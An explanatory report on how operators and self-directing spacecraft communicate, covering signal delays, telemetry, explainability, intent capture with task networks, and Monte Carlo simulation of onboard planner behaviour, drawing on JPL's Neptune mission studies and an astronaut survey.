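# How people and self-directing spacecraft communicate, and how to interpret what the machine reports

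## What do a self-directing spacecraft and its operators have to tell each other?

Spacecraft operations is the work of directing a spacecraft after launch and monitoring its condition. Operators, who are responsible for what the spacecraft does, may work in a control room on Earth or aboard as crew. Operators on Earth send commands over a radio uplink and receive scientific data and telemetry over a downlink. Telemetry consists of the measurements and event messages that a spacecraft sends about itself. Traditionally, the commands form a fixed list, such as taking a picture at a set time, turning the antenna, and then taking the next picture.

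Onboard autonomy is software on a spacecraft that chooses or changes actions without waiting for a command from Earth. Using AI to plan a mission is not by itself onboard autonomy. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) gives an example of each. People on Earth planned actions for NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and checked the plan on a simulated copy of the rover before sending it. AEGIS, a specialized program, selects scientific targets on board. Operators saw the plan before the rover acted on it, but they learn what AEGIS selected afterwards, from whatever the spacecraft sends back.

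### One exchange, step by step

*Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, 2021) describes what operators would need on an imagined mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. Most of the team work at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs many of NASA's planetary missions. They chose Neptune because the long communication delay, limited bandwidth and short flybys make an autonomous spacecraft attractive but also hard to operate.

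Suppose the spacecraft is about to fly past Triton. Scientists and engineers first agree on their intent, meaning the goals, priorities and limits they give it instead of a fixed list of commands. They want a map of part of the surface. If a plume erupts, they want pictures of it even if that makes the map somewhat worse, and they want the battery and data storage to stay within bounds. They simulate what might happen, adjust the goals and send them to the spacecraft.

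The goals go to an onboard planner, software that decides which activities to run and when, within limits that operators set. (Perseverance has one.) Halfway through the mapping, detection software finds a plume in an image. Before anyone on Earth knows about the plume, the planner interrupts the mapping, schedules both cameras and the spectrometer to observe the plume, and rearranges the remaining mapping to lose as little coverage as it can.

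Later the spacecraft sends down a selection of its data, and the team has to work out from it what the spacecraft did during the flyby, what condition it is in now, and why there is a hole in the map. The answers shape the next set of goals. If the plume was real, the scientists may want a second look on the next pass, and if the detector misfired, somebody has to adjust it. The team also bases the next plan on the battery charge and free storage it infers from the data, so a mistake in reading this downlink carries over into the next uplink.

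Operators send the spacecraft their intent, and it sends back, among other things, machine reports, which are its statements about what it observed, what state it is in, and what it did or why. Neither is much use without the other. Castano and colleagues point out that the people reading the downlink need to know in some detail what the uplink team asked for to judge whether the spacecraft's behavior was consistent with it.

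### Near Earth, far away, and on board

The difficulty of all this depends on where the operators are. Three settings are easy to confuse, partly because people use "real time" in all of them.

Satellites near Earth often have very little communication delay and plenty of bandwidth for engineering data. Operators can practically "joystick" them, as Castano and colleagues put it. Some teams watch continuously, while others leave routine operation to automatic systems and step in when something goes wrong. Distance is not the main reason for autonomy here. Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, argues that modern missions often exceed what continuous human oversight can manage. For example, large constellations such as Starlink increasingly rely on automated procedures to predict close approaches and avoid collisions. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (2026) describes a similar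 shift inside single satellites, towards interpreting telemetry and reacting to faults in orbit. Real time has its everyday meaning in this setting, because an operator in contact with the satellite can watch an event as it happens and intervene before it ends.

According to NASA's *Mars Relay Network*, a signal takes about 3 to 22.4 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on where the planets are in their orbits. Mars's rotation also puts Earth below a rover's horizon for about 12 hours a day. Rovers therefore send most of their data to orbiters passing overhead, at up to two million bits per second, and the orbiters forward it to Earth. From February to May 2026, the orbiters together relayed an average of about 3.2 billion bits (400 megabytes) a day, a modest amount for two rovers.

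The rover teams must also read it quickly, because the results have to reach the planners before the last uplink of the day. A lander in trouble can usually stop what it is doing and wait for help, but a spacecraft flying past a moon keeps moving. Castano and colleagues note that failing to respond within a very short time may result in the loss of the mission.

"Real time" data from a spacecraft is relayed or displayed as it arrives, but it may already be minutes old. When Perseverance landed in 2021, NASA says, an orbiter received its landing data in real time and immediately transmitted it to Earth. The orbiter did not store the data first, but people on Earth were still watching events that had happened minutes earlier. The "real time" displays in a control room update as the ground system processes incoming data, so they also show the spacecraft as it was when it sent the data.

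In the third setting, some of the operators are aboard the spacecraft. NASA has run its crewed missions mainly from the ground, which Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, attributes to their closeness to Earth. With almost no communication delay, a large support team on the ground allowed smaller crews and simpler vehicles. This arrangement works less well as the delay grows. Frank reports simulated missions with delays from about a second to five minutes, in which the mental workload of crew and flight controllers generally increased with the delay.

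Communication would be worse for a crew at Mars. In *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, McBrayer, Chai and Judd calculated one-way delays of roughly 15 to 20 minutes during the stay, with a maximum of about 22 minutes over the whole mission. They also found that every mission they studied would lose reliable contact once, for two to three weeks, when the Sun comes between the crew and Earth. They assumed that the link fails within two degrees of the Sun, though the true angle depends on the radio frequency. Robotic missions suspend most activity during such a period, but a crew has to go on living and working with whatever help the onboard software can give.

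An astronaut can talk with an onboard assistant in real time and get an answer while a problem is still unfolding. For operators on Earth, messages to and from the same spacecraft are delayed, as they are with a rover. The spacecraft therefore has two groups of operators, and the crew learns of a fault many minutes before the group on Earth.

### A 20-minute delay, worked through

Suppose a signal takes 20 minutes to travel between the spacecraft and Earth. If something happens on the spacecraft at 12:00, the report reaches Earth at 12:20. An immediate reply reaches the spacecraft at 12:40, and the operators see its effect at 13:00 at the earliest.

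NASA's *Reference Systems*, a chapter of an introduction to spaceflight, gives the standard terms. One-way light time is the time a signal takes to cross, and mission teams record both when an event happens at the spacecraft and when Earth receives the signal. Write *t* for the time of the event, *L* for the one-way light time and *d* for the time people spend deciding. Then

- people learn of the event at *t* + *L*;
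- their response arrives at about *t* + 2*L* + *d*.

The second line is approximate because Earth and the spacecraft both move while the signals travel. In practice *d* is rarely zero. An hour's discussion delays the response from 12:40 to 13:40. If the rover is out of sight or no orbiter is overhead, the wait for the next contact adds to the delay.

At 12:20 the operators see the spacecraft as it was at 12:00, and anything they send will act on it as it is at 12:40 or later, so they have to decide for a state they can only predict. A command that left Earth at 12:10 also arrives at 12:30, although its senders could not have known about the event at 12:00. This is manageable when the spacecraft follows a fixed list of commands, but if it may have changed its own plan in the meantime, the operators also have to predict its choices.

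On November 14, 2026, Voyager 1's team learned that the spacecraft had stopped sending science and engineering data, according to NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026). It was still transmitting a carrier, the plain radio tone onto which a spacecraft normally loads its data (Foust, *Light-day journey*, 2026). A strong carrier is evidence that the transmitter works and the antenna points at Earth, but it reveals very little else. Voyager 1 was then one light-day away, about 25.9 billion kilometers, so its team had to wait two days for an answer to any question they sent.

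### What comes down, and what stays behind

Castano and colleagues describe three general types of engineering data that JPL missions use. The oldest and most widely used is the time series, a set of repeated measurements of one quantity, such as a temperature or a battery voltage, which engineers call a channel. Event records were added later because engineers found time series alone limiting. Each record marks a single occurrence on board with a short message. Data products are larger packages with varied contents, such as a snapshot of the computer's memory.

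In the Triton example, a time series might show the battery draining faster than planned around the middle of the flyby. An event record might show that the detector found a plume and that mapping stopped. To learn why the planner dropped one part of the map and kept another, the team would want a data product containing the image, the tasks under consideration and the state of the spacecraft at that moment. This data product is the most informative of the three, but it also takes the most bandwidth to send.

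The amount of data in a report matters because engineering data and science data share the link. The Saturn probe Cassini had over 13,000 different measurements to send, according to NASA's *Telecom*, and spacecraft designers arrange for the important ones to be sent more often than the rest. At 82,950 bits per second, one of Cassini's data rates, an uncompressed image of a million pixels, at eight bits each, takes about a minute and a half to send. A message of a hundred characters takes a hundredth of a second. When an operator asks for the image behind a decision, sending it uses capacity that could carry ten thousand such messages or another science image, and the scientists may well prefer the science image.

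Long delays and narrow links are among the main reasons for letting a spacecraft make its own decisions, but they also keep much of the evidence about those decisions from reaching the ground. Castano and colleagues say that sending the spacecraft's entire state every time the planner runs may be infeasible, so operators have to fill the gaps with models. Operators need the link most during anomalies, but *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026) observes that the communication rate falls substantially then, citing the Jupiter probe Galileo and the technology test mission Deep Space 1.

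Deep Space 1 also tested a very short status report. Onboard software summarized the spacecraft's health and selected one of four radio tones, which small, cheap antennas could pick up. In NASA's description, one tone might mean that all is well, and the others that the spacecraft needs contact within a month, within a week, or immediately. From these two bits of information, operators can decide when to book a large antenna, but they can't learn what went wrong.

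### One expected outcome, or many

When a spacecraft follows a fixed command sequence, its operators know what should have happened and can usually compare the telemetry with a single prediction. If they asked for forty images in a certain order, they expect forty images in that order, and a missing image is a sign of trouble. Automatic checks raise an alarm when a value crosses a limit or when two activities that should never overlap do.

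Suppose the operators instead give the same forty images to an onboard planner as a goal, with permission to interrupt for a plume. Forty images and no plume would be a good result, and so would thirty-one images and a close study of a plume. If the camera reset itself and the planner had to fit the remaining images into the time left, thirty-four might be the best possible result. All of these outcomes are consistent with the operators' request. But the spacecraft could also return thirty-one images because its detector mistook bright ice for a plume, even though it followed its instructions perfectly.

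The tools that Castano and colleagues propose compare the telemetry with thousands of simulated outcomes, grouped by similarity. This helps, but a match shows only that the team had foreseen the behavior. To determine whether the plume was there, operators need to know what led the spacecraft to its choice.

### Explanation, interpretability, awareness and reliance

From here on, an explanation means an account, made for a person to use, of why the machine reached a decision or conclusion. "Mapping stopped because the detector found a plume, and plumes had the higher priority" is an explanation. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how the system itself works. A planner is interpretable if an engineer can read its rules and work out by hand what it will do, even if it never explains its decisions. A neural network that detects plumes may come with a fluent explanation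 even though its inner workings are almost impossible to follow.

Writers in the field don't use "explainability" and "interpretability" consistently. Kotowski, Wilczyński and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explainable and Secure AI for Space Mission Operations*, remark that people often use the two words interchangeably, then distinguish them in much the same way. Explainability concerns understandable reasons, usually given after the fact, while interpretability concerns a direct grasp of how the model works. They use "transparency" for openness about how developers built and trained a system. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* says operators should be able to trace the reasoning behind a decision and calls this explainable AI, although tracing the reasoning sounds at least as much like interpretability. Readers therefore have to check whether each author means direct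 insight into how the system works or an explanation of what it did.

The remaining two terms concern the person. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An operator who knows that the battery is at 40 percent, but not that this is too low for the next flyby, has only the first part. Appropriate reliance is following the machine when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. An operator who accepts every plume report will accept false ones, and one who rejects every report will miss real plumes. Greater trust can therefore do harm, as when an explanation makes people more willing to believe an unreliable detector.

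## Why is understandable communication with such spacecraft called a gap?

In 2021, Castano and colleagues wrote that researchers had "never" studied the operation of autonomous deep-space missions in enough detail for use in mission concepts, the early designs that help a space agency judge whether a mission is feasible. Operators already had experience with onboard autonomy, which by then let Mars rovers drive long distances and collect data on targets that their software selected. But nobody had worked out in that much detail what staff, tools and procedures a team would need once software made many of the decisions on a mission.

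Castano and colleagues began to address this gap. They tested mock-ups of their tools with JPL operators and scientists and judged the mock-ups suitable, though they called the results preliminary. They postponed work on tools that would explain a predicted outcome or advise operators how to change their goals. Since then, Perseverance's operators have gained flight experience with an onboard planner. Underwood, Figueroa and colleagues describe ASTRA, an orbital demonstration of NASA software that combines anomaly detection, diagnosis and mission management. The 2021 statement no longer accurately describes what has flown, but a successful flight of autonomous software doesn't by itself show that its operators understood it.

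The wider argument for a gap has four premises:

1. Onboard autonomy is most useful where contact with Earth is worst.
2. It makes many outcomes acceptable, so operators find it harder to tell normal behavior from faulty behavior.
3. The data they need to explain a decision may not fit the downlink.
4. People who cannot follow a system will not use it, or will use it badly.

If the first three hold, operators will understand least about the spacecraft that most need autonomy. The fourth makes this a practical problem, because without it operators might lose nothing by not knowing the machine's reasons.

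### Is autonomy most useful where contact is worst?

A radio signal from Neptune takes about four hours to reach Earth. If the spacecraft in the Triton example reported a plume and waited for instructions, the instructions would arrive more than eight hours later, after the flyby had ended. In the earlier notation, a spacecraft has to act on its own if the event ends in less than 2*L* + *d*.

Distance alone doesn't create this need. Voyager 1's team can usually wait two days for an answer because little around the spacecraft changes in that time. Castano and colleagues accordingly mention poor communication together with changing surroundings or a short mission.

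Autonomy can also be useful where the delay is negligible. A signal from the Moon takes only 1.3 seconds to reach Earth, yet NASA plans to test AstroNav, software that updates a spacecraft's navigation on board, on a lunar orbit mission it aims to launch in late 2027. NASA justifies the software partly by distance, but also by congestion in the communication networks as more missions fly at once.

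In Earth orbit, the main pressure comes instead from the growth of constellations. Halliwell (2026), in *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, asks whether the industry will let AI help manage them. In Kratos' *Autonomy On Orbit*, an interviewee named Cunio makes the business case that staff are one of the larger costs of most complex enterprises, and that if a startup's team can run 10 or 50 satellites as easily as one, the startup can attempt missions that only work with a constellation. Kratos has a commercial interest because it sells satellite ground systems, but the European Space Agency also describes the overhead of operating constellations as a problem. The agency wants software that interprets all of a satellite's telemetry and responds in real time, partly because operators need to know a satellite's condition to dispose of it safely.

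An operator who divides an eight-hour shift among 50 satellites has less than ten minutes for each. The link may carry plenty of data, but the operator doesn't have time to read it all. The gap argument still applies, but the scarce resource is operators' attention rather than bandwidth. The first premise is right about fast events in deep space, but it leaves out satellites like these, where commercial demand for autonomy is perhaps most immediate.

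### How autonomy can hide a fault

A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much an onboard planner can weaken the warning when only thirty-one of forty requested images arrive.

Suppose that a camera fault occurs in 2 percent of flybys, and that half of the flybys with a fault return about thirty-one images. With a fixed command list, only 1 percent of healthy flybys do so. With an onboard planner, 20 percent do, because the planner often has a good reason to drop some images. To update the odds of a fault, multiply them by

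*R* = P(31 images | fault) / P(31 images | no fault).

For the fixed list, *R* is 0.5/0.01 = 50. This raises the odds of a fault from 2:98 to 100:98, or about 50 percent. For the planner, *R* is only 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which gives odds of 5:98, or about 5 percent. With the planner, the same result therefore gives engineers much less reason to suspect a fault, and they need other evidence, such as an event record of a camera reset.

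Autonomy can also hide the symptoms of a fault. In one of Castano and colleagues' scenarios, the software adjusts the exposure time and the number of exposures according to the noise in the images. If the camera slowly degraded, the pictures might still look fine while the exposures grew longer. In another scenario, the spacecraft uses more power than expected during an engine burn, so fault-protection software interrupts an observation and the planner reschedules it. The scientists still get their picture, but it shows no sign of the power problem.

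These scenarios make the second premise plausible, but they come from an imagined mission, so they aren't evidence of how often operators of real autonomous spacecraft miss a fault that they would have caught under a fixed command list. Onboard software can also make faults easier to see. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* (Anderson, 2026) gives the example of a navigation sensor damaged by debris. Software could stop using the sensor's readings, begin a diagnosis and notify the ground before anyone noticed a problem. If the spacecraft made the same correction without reporting it, its operators would be worse informed than if it had done nothing.

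### Evidence that operators cannot get

Cassini's data rates showed that a detailed record can compete with science images for the link, but in some cases the evidence no longer exists. In another of the Neptune scenarios, software monitors for magnetic reconnection, in which the planet's field lines connect with one another. If it detects an event, it saves the full data for downlink. Otherwise, it discards the data. If the software misses an event, operators can't recover the data, however much bandwidth they have.

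If the spacecraft keeps records, the problem is mostly timing. It can store a log during a flyby and send parts of it over the following weeks. Similarly, under a proposal published in The Space Review, military spacecraft would record every decision they made while out of contact, in a form that nobody could alter, and the chain of command would audit the record once contact returned. Anderson suggests studying a similar compromise for crews, who would get a minimal explanation at the time and a more detailed log afterwards.

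Both ideas work better for holding someone accountable than for deciding what to do next. If the log arrives after the next uplink has been sent, it can't improve that uplink, and if the spacecraft fails, the log may never arrive. The third premise is therefore sound for a deep-space mission with a slow link and a short planning cycle. It is much weaker for a satellite near Earth, and it doesn't apply to a crew, who are on board with the data.

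### Four people instead of eighty

A crew can lack information for other reasons. *Extreme Problem Solving*, by McTigue, Parisi and colleagues, examines how anomalies, or unexpected behavior that needs investigation, are handled on the International Space Station. More than 80 experts in 22 specialties, each with its own console, are ready to respond immediately, and together they have over 600 years of console experience with their systems. They diagnose the problem from telemetry, give the crew procedures and oversee the work as it happens. The crew often can't see the data the experts use, and its training encourages it to follow their procedures to the letter.

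On the way to Mars, a crew of about four would have to handle the urgent part of this work. Experts on Earth could still help, but their advice would arrive late. McTigue and colleagues, a group affiliated with NASA's Ames Research Center, count 67 high-priority anomalies on the station from 2002 to 2019. Of these, 18 involved the station's subsystems and required urgent diagnosis, or about one a year. At that rate, a three-year Mars mission would have about three. This estimate is rough because a Mars vehicle would differ from the station in size and age, and its crew could not count on spare parts from Earth.

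McTigue and colleagues also observed NASA's anomaly teams and interviewed astronauts and flight controllers. They concluded that a crew would need better access to data, training on demand, and help with troubleshooting. They reject "mission control in a box", an AI that replaces the experts. They say software may be very useful for monitoring data and recognizing patterns, but people are better than existing technology at solving unfamiliar problems.

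That comparison dates from about 2021 and is less relevant now because AI models have improved so much. Limited onboard computing power is a more lasting constraint. Anderson, citing work from 2023, notes that it has kept demonstrations of AI on spacecraft to relatively simple algorithms.

The staffing figures are strong evidence that crews will lose help they now depend on, but they don't show how much the software replacing that help must explain. The crew might not need to know the software's reasoning if it could resolve every anomaly by itself. But if it can do only part of the work, a person has to finish the rest, so the crew must know what the software has ruled out, what it has changed and which of its conclusions are uncertain. McTigue and colleagues expect this second case, and want the onboard system to be a good team member whose behavior the crew can observe and predict.

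### What astronauts want

Anderson's doctoral dissertation at Colorado State University includes a survey of possible users. The abstract gives the population as N=123, which is the number of people invited, not the number who responded. Anderson invited 73 people in NASA's astronaut office and 50 in its analog astronaut office, whose members take part in simulated missions on Earth. Twenty-seven people began the survey in June and July 2025, and 25 finished it. Seventeen of the 27 were analog astronauts, and eight were astronauts who had flown in space.

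None of them preferred a fully autonomous AI. Sixteen favored collaboration between human and AI, and 14 favored human decisions with AI as a tool, so at least three chose both. Anderson also asked about four situations:

- control of life support and the rationing of supplies;
- routine checks of fuel, trajectory and equipment;
- a broken carbon dioxide scrubber, with the backup running;
- a micrometeorite hole through which the cabin is losing air.

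In every situation, the most popular role for the AI was a supervised assistant. Depending on the situation, up to 84 percent of respondents wanted its decisions to be fully explainable, and up to 92 percent wanted it to be error-free at least 99 percent of the time. Nearly all wanted people to be able to override it at any time. They would accept more risk from AI in scientific experiments than in life support, navigation or emergency response.

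The sample is small, and Anderson calculates a margin of error of 17.6 percentage points. That margin assumes the 25 were randomly selected from the 123, but they were volunteers, and Anderson acknowledges that people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. The results are still useful because astronauts are few and hard to recruit, and sampling error probably doesn't explain why none of the 25 preferred full autonomy.

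The implications of this preference are less clear. The survey asked about reliability, explanation and override in separate questions, so respondents could ask for as much as possible of each. An astronaut in a leaking cabin has to trade them off, because air escapes while they read an explanation. Some respondents noted that real-time explanations may not always be feasible. People may also want an explanation but use the system well without one. Anderson concludes that explainability is central to whether crews accept AI decisions, but the survey measured what people asked for, and no respondent had to accept or reject an actual decision.

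Complaints about "black boxes", systems whose workings users can't follow, are reasonable but limited in the same way. Anderson describes how hard it is to believe an AI when the user doesn't know the answer either, and in the survey's open comments, respondents raised accountability and verification as well as explanation. In the Kratos article, Cunio sees verification and accountability becoming more prominent as satellites make more of their own decisions.

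Developers already try to meet the demand for understandable communication. NASA promotes MEDOS, a software agent that compares telemetry with known kinds of events, partly for its "transparent and easily understood" measure of confidence. But if that measure isn't calibrated, it can still mislead an operator who understands it easily.

The fourth premise also covers people who use a system too much. Anderson warns that crews relying heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. Only experiments that compare people's decisions with and without explanations can show whether explanations lead people to rely on the system appropriately.

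### Would thorough testing be enough?

An engineer might argue that spacecraft software, like a thermostat, should have a narrow job and be tested so thoroughly that operators don't need to follow its reasoning. Some flight experience supports this view. Advanced Space (2024) used CAPSTONE, a small satellite near the Moon, to test a neural-network program that calculates and validates maneuvers without a person in the loop.

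The company Starfish went further on its Remora mission, according to the space business publication Payload. A spacecraft approached its target, took photographs and backed away while the team sent "zero commands". Starfish's Bennett said the spacecraft had made all its choices correctly. A person could still call an emergency stop during the maneuver.

For a bounded task like this, a good test record and a stop command may well be more useful than an explanation, but the record is hard to get. If a system fails in 1 percent of cases, independently each time, its chance of succeeding *n* times in a row is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below 5 percent at *n* = 299. Engineers therefore need about 300 successes in a row to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent. A deep-space mission cannot fly past Triton 300 times, but simulations can supply the cases if they resemble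 what the spacecraft will meet.

A system that is right 99 percent of the time still makes about ten mistakes in a thousand decisions, and an operator cannot tell from that figure which ten are wrong. An operator who suspects that a particular decision is wrong needs evidence about that decision.

Situations that nobody tested are harder still. Tremper (2026), in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space*, argues that AI isn't yet intelligent enough to handle the unknown and keep travelers safe. Camp (2026), in *Space tech*, holds that AI struggles with unprecedented events and that human experts should remain the ultimate decision makers. These judgments may soon be outdated at the current pace of AI progress, but engineers will still only be able to test for situations that they or their simulators have produced. McTigue and colleagues are concerned with the malfunctions that nobody anticipated.

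Testing and explanation therefore can't replace each other. The more a task varies and the more harm a mistake could do, the less adequate a test record is on its own. Anderson recommends more rigorous tests when the stakes are higher, and the same could reasonably apply to explanations. For a program that picks rocks to photograph, a short record of its choices is probably enough, but a program that controls the crew's air supply needs a fuller explanation.

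### A mission without commands

In September, Wall (2026) reported in *'Without a single command from the ground'* that AstroForge, a California company that wants to mine asteroids, plans to launch Autonomy-1 in 2027 and complete the mission without any commands from Earth after separation from the rocket. The company hopes to run large groups of mining spacecraft, and controlling each one by hand would be difficult and expensive, according to Футуро's *Компанія з видобутку копалин на астероїдах*, a Ukrainian version of the report. AstroForge's solution is Solo, an AI control system that runs on top of the company's conventional flight software.

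AstroForge plans to test Solo in two steps. The first is DeepSpace-2, a mission to a near-Earth asteroid, on which Solo will run in "shadow mode". It will process data from the spacecraft and make decisions, but the spacecraft won't carry them out. This should let engineers look for bad decisions before they can do harm. The second is Autonomy-1, in Earth orbit, on which Solo will be in control.

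As of early December 2026, Autonomy-1 is still a plan. AstroForge advertises a late-2026 launch for the deep-space mission that comes before it. Autonomy-1 has a place on the first flight of Stoke Space's Nova rocket. Dinner (2026), in *Stoke Space raises $1 billion for fully reusable rockets*, reported in September that Stoke was aiming to launch Nova in early 2027, but first launches of new rockets are often delayed.

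Autonomy-1 challenges the gap argument less than it may seem to, because AstroForge is giving up only the uplink. The spacecraft will still send telemetry, and according to Футуро one purpose is to let people understand its decisions. In *Flight Software at AstroForge*, the company's chief executive, Gialich, counts clear and actionable information for operators among the marks of successful flight software. Autonomy-1's operators won't be able to use that information to stop a mistake during the flight, but they can use it to decide whether to trust Solo with the next spacecraft.

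The mission also won't test the hardest case, because AstroForge can receive far more data from Earth orbit than from a distant asteroid, where a weak link would limit what its engineers could learn. In 2025 the company had communication problems with Odin, a spacecraft on its way to fly past an asteroid, and lost it. If Autonomy-1 succeeds, it will show that a spacecraft can finish a simple mission without commands, but not that operators with little data could work out why a harder mission had failed.

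### Which premises are shown, and which are assumed

The limits on contact are the best supported part of the argument. Signal delay and data rates establish the first and third premises for deep-space missions with fast events, though near Earth the need for autonomy has more to do with staffing. The second premise follows from letting a planner choose among acceptable outcomes, but no one knows how many faults operators miss as a result.

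The fourth premise is mostly an assumption. Astronauts say they want explanations, and McTigue and colleagues give good reasons why a small crew would need to work closely with its software. Neither shows that people use autonomous systems less well without explanations, or that adding explanations would fix the problem. So the case for sending operators more evidence is stronger than the case for any particular kind of explanation.

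## How can operators state what they want and learn in advance what the machine may do?

A scientist can ask a colleague to map a moon and watch for plumes, and leave the rest to the colleague's judgment. An onboard planner needs explicit rules about how much of the map to give up to observe a plume, how far the battery may drain, and how many pictures are enough. Researchers use the term "intent capture" for getting these rules from people and putting them in a form that software can use.

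JPL's *Mission Operations Planning for Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft* (2022) gives the example of an intent to collect more than 15 hours of magnetic measurements and, if the spacecraft detects plumes, to make five observations at given sun angles. The planner turns this into steps such as waking up, warming up an instrument and turning on a camera.

### What people have to write down

With the tools Castano and colleagues designed for the Neptune mission, scientists and engineers specify goals, priorities, measures of progress, and ranges for whatever is uncertain. Each task has its own conditions and resource limits.

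Priorities are hard to write down. Vaquero, Rossi and colleagues explain in *A Knowledge Engineering Framework for Mission Operations of Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft* (2022) that missions don't usually record how their goals relate to one another. Those relationships emerge in meetings, and people may be unable to state formally what they want or to see all the trade-offs. The team can't meet when a plume appears halfway through a flyby, so it has to decide beforehand whether a plume justifies interrupting the mapping.

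A measure of progress turns a goal into a number. If a campaign needs to observe ten plumes, each one might count as 10 percent. Other measures use hours of observation or the share of a surface mapped. The measure has to capture what people care about, which is easy to get wrong. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft: Downlink Analysis of Onboard Decisions and Execution Anomalies* (Bhamidipati, Rossi and Castano, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which a vibrating spacecraft takes three blurry images. The camera completes every step, so the software logs the task as a success, although the images are useless to the scientists. The paper's format therefore has a separate entry for whether the task achieved its scientific goal.

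The team supplies probabilities for uncertain quantities. Engineers might estimate how often the camera resets, or give an activity's shortest, most likely and longest durations. Scientists might estimate how many plumes are active and how long each lasts.

### A small task network

A task network is a set of tasks and the conditions, shared resources and ordering rules that link them. MEXEC, planning software that JPL has used in operations on the small satellite ASTERIA, takes its goals in this form. Each MEXEC task has an identifier, a priority, constraints that must hold for it to run, and impacts, which are the changes it should make to the spacecraft. Large tasks can contain smaller ones, so "photograph the plume" might consist of pointing the camera, taking the images and storing them.

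Suppose a team wants to map a moon's surface in six strips, photograph a plume if the detector finds one, and never let the battery fall below 40 percent. With invented numbers, the network could look like this:

| Task | Priority | Constraints | Impact on battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph the plume | High | Detector has reported a plume; camera free; battery stays at 40% or above | −10 points |
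| Map one strip (six of these) | Lower | Strip in view; camera free; battery stays at 40% or above | −4 points each |

The two kinds of task affect each other because both use the camera and the battery. The planner keeps a timeline of known and predicted values for each shared resource, and it schedules a task only at times when every constraint is met.

The battery starts at 70 percent. If no plume appears, six strips use 24 points and leave 46 percent. If the detector reports a plume after the third strip, the battery is at 58 percent. The planner then schedules the photographs, which bring the battery to 48 percent, and two more strips, which bring it to 40. The sixth strip would take it to 36, so the planner drops it. The same request can therefore produce either a complete map or a map with one strip missing and a set of plume photographs, and the team can trace the missing strip to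 a particular rule.

The planner works with predicted battery levels, which may be wrong. A second program, the executive, therefore checks the constraints again as each task is about to start and while it runs. It can delay or abort the task. The software still cannot guarantee that the battery will never fall below the limit, because heaters and computers go on drawing power after the executive has stopped every optional task. A careful team would therefore set the limit well above the level at which the spacecraft is in danger.

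The priorities may also not match what the scientists meant. If plume pictures always outrank mapping, the planner should give up the entire map for them when necessary. The team could instead assign values, say 5 for the plume pictures and 2 for each map strip, so that the planner would give up two strips for the plume pictures but not three. *Onboard Scheduling and Execution for an Autonomous Europa Lander Mission* describes a task network driven by such values, called utilities, for a proposed lander on Jupiter's moon Europa. Utilities allow finer trade-offs, but the scientists have to agree on numbers, which are harder to debate than a ranking.

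In Castano and colleagues' design, scientists pick targets on a three-dimensional model of the moon, and the software translates their choices into tasks, so they don't have to draw the network themselves. An autonomy engineer, who understands both the planner and ordinary operations, oversees how everyone's tasks are merged into one network.

### Running the flyby before it happens

Operators can't read the planner's choices off the uplink, but they can simulate the flyby many times. The method, known as Monte Carlo simulation, works as follows:

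1. Draw a random value for each uncertain quantity, such as whether a plume is active and how much power a strip uses.
2. Run a simulated spacecraft under those conditions, with the planner making its own decisions.
3. Record which goals it achieved and how close it came to its limits.
4. Repeat this thousands of times with new values.
5. Group similar outcomes and count how often each group occurs.
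6. Look into the bad outcomes, revise the goals and run everything again.

In the small network, suppose that a plume appears after the third strip in 30 percent of flybys, and that each strip uses either 4 or 4.5 points of battery, with equal probability. Ten thousand runs would fall into roughly these groups:

- 7,000 with all six strips and no plume;
- 1,500 with plume pictures and five strips;
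- 1,500 with plume pictures and only four strips.

The scientists may be unhappy about the four-strip maps. If they shorten the plume observation to use 7 points of battery instead of 10, the planner can fit in five strips whenever a plume appears, and the last group disappears. They then know before the flyby that saving three points adds a strip to the map in half of the cases with a plume.

JPL's simulator models the spacecraft's position, temperature, energy and data storage. It runs MEXEC itself but uses a stand-in for the plume detector. Each run covers many hours of activity, so JPL spreads the runs over many computers. While people are still proposing goals, they see a quick preview that typically covers only the most likely case.

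Perseverance's operators already have a narrower form of this. JPL lists a tool, Copilot, that assesses how variation in activity lengths affects the rover's plan. The Neptune work adds scientific events and faults, with which there is much less experience.

### What ten thousand runs leave out

More runs reduce only random sampling error. If an outcome has probability *p*, the standard error of an estimate from *N* runs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). For an outcome with a 2 percent probability and 10,000 runs, the standard error is 0.14 percentage points, which is small enough for planning.

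Running more simulations does not correct errors in the model. If the model assumes that plumes appear in 30 percent of flybys but they actually appear in 10 percent, the spacecraft will return the complete map 90 percent of the time, while the simulations will still predict about 70 percent even after another million runs.

Omitting a possibility from the predictions can be worse than misjudging its probability. Suppose each strip uses 6 points of battery, a value nobody thought to sample, while the planner still assumes 4. After three strips and the shortened plume observation, the battery is at 45 percent. The planner calculates that another strip would leave 41 percent and schedules it, but the strip would actually leave 39. Only the executive can now keep the battery from falling below its limit, and none of the 10,000 predictions includes this case. If the engineers had copied the planner's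 figure into the simulator, the two would agree even though both were wrong.

Vaquero and colleagues accept that no team can anticipate every scenario. They also note that errors can arise because a mission uses several models of the same spacecraft, and an engineer may update one and forget another. They propose a "modeling consistency lead" who must approve each change and make sure the owners of the other models update theirs to match.

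Model errors also affect what operators can conclude after the flyby. According to JPL's *Operations for Autonomy* (2023), engineers who used to check whether behavior was "nominal" will have to ask whether it is "in family", meaning similar to the predictions. A method by Bhamidipati and colleagues scores that similarity automatically by comparing when each task ran and how quantities such as battery charge changed, while allowing for shifts in timing.

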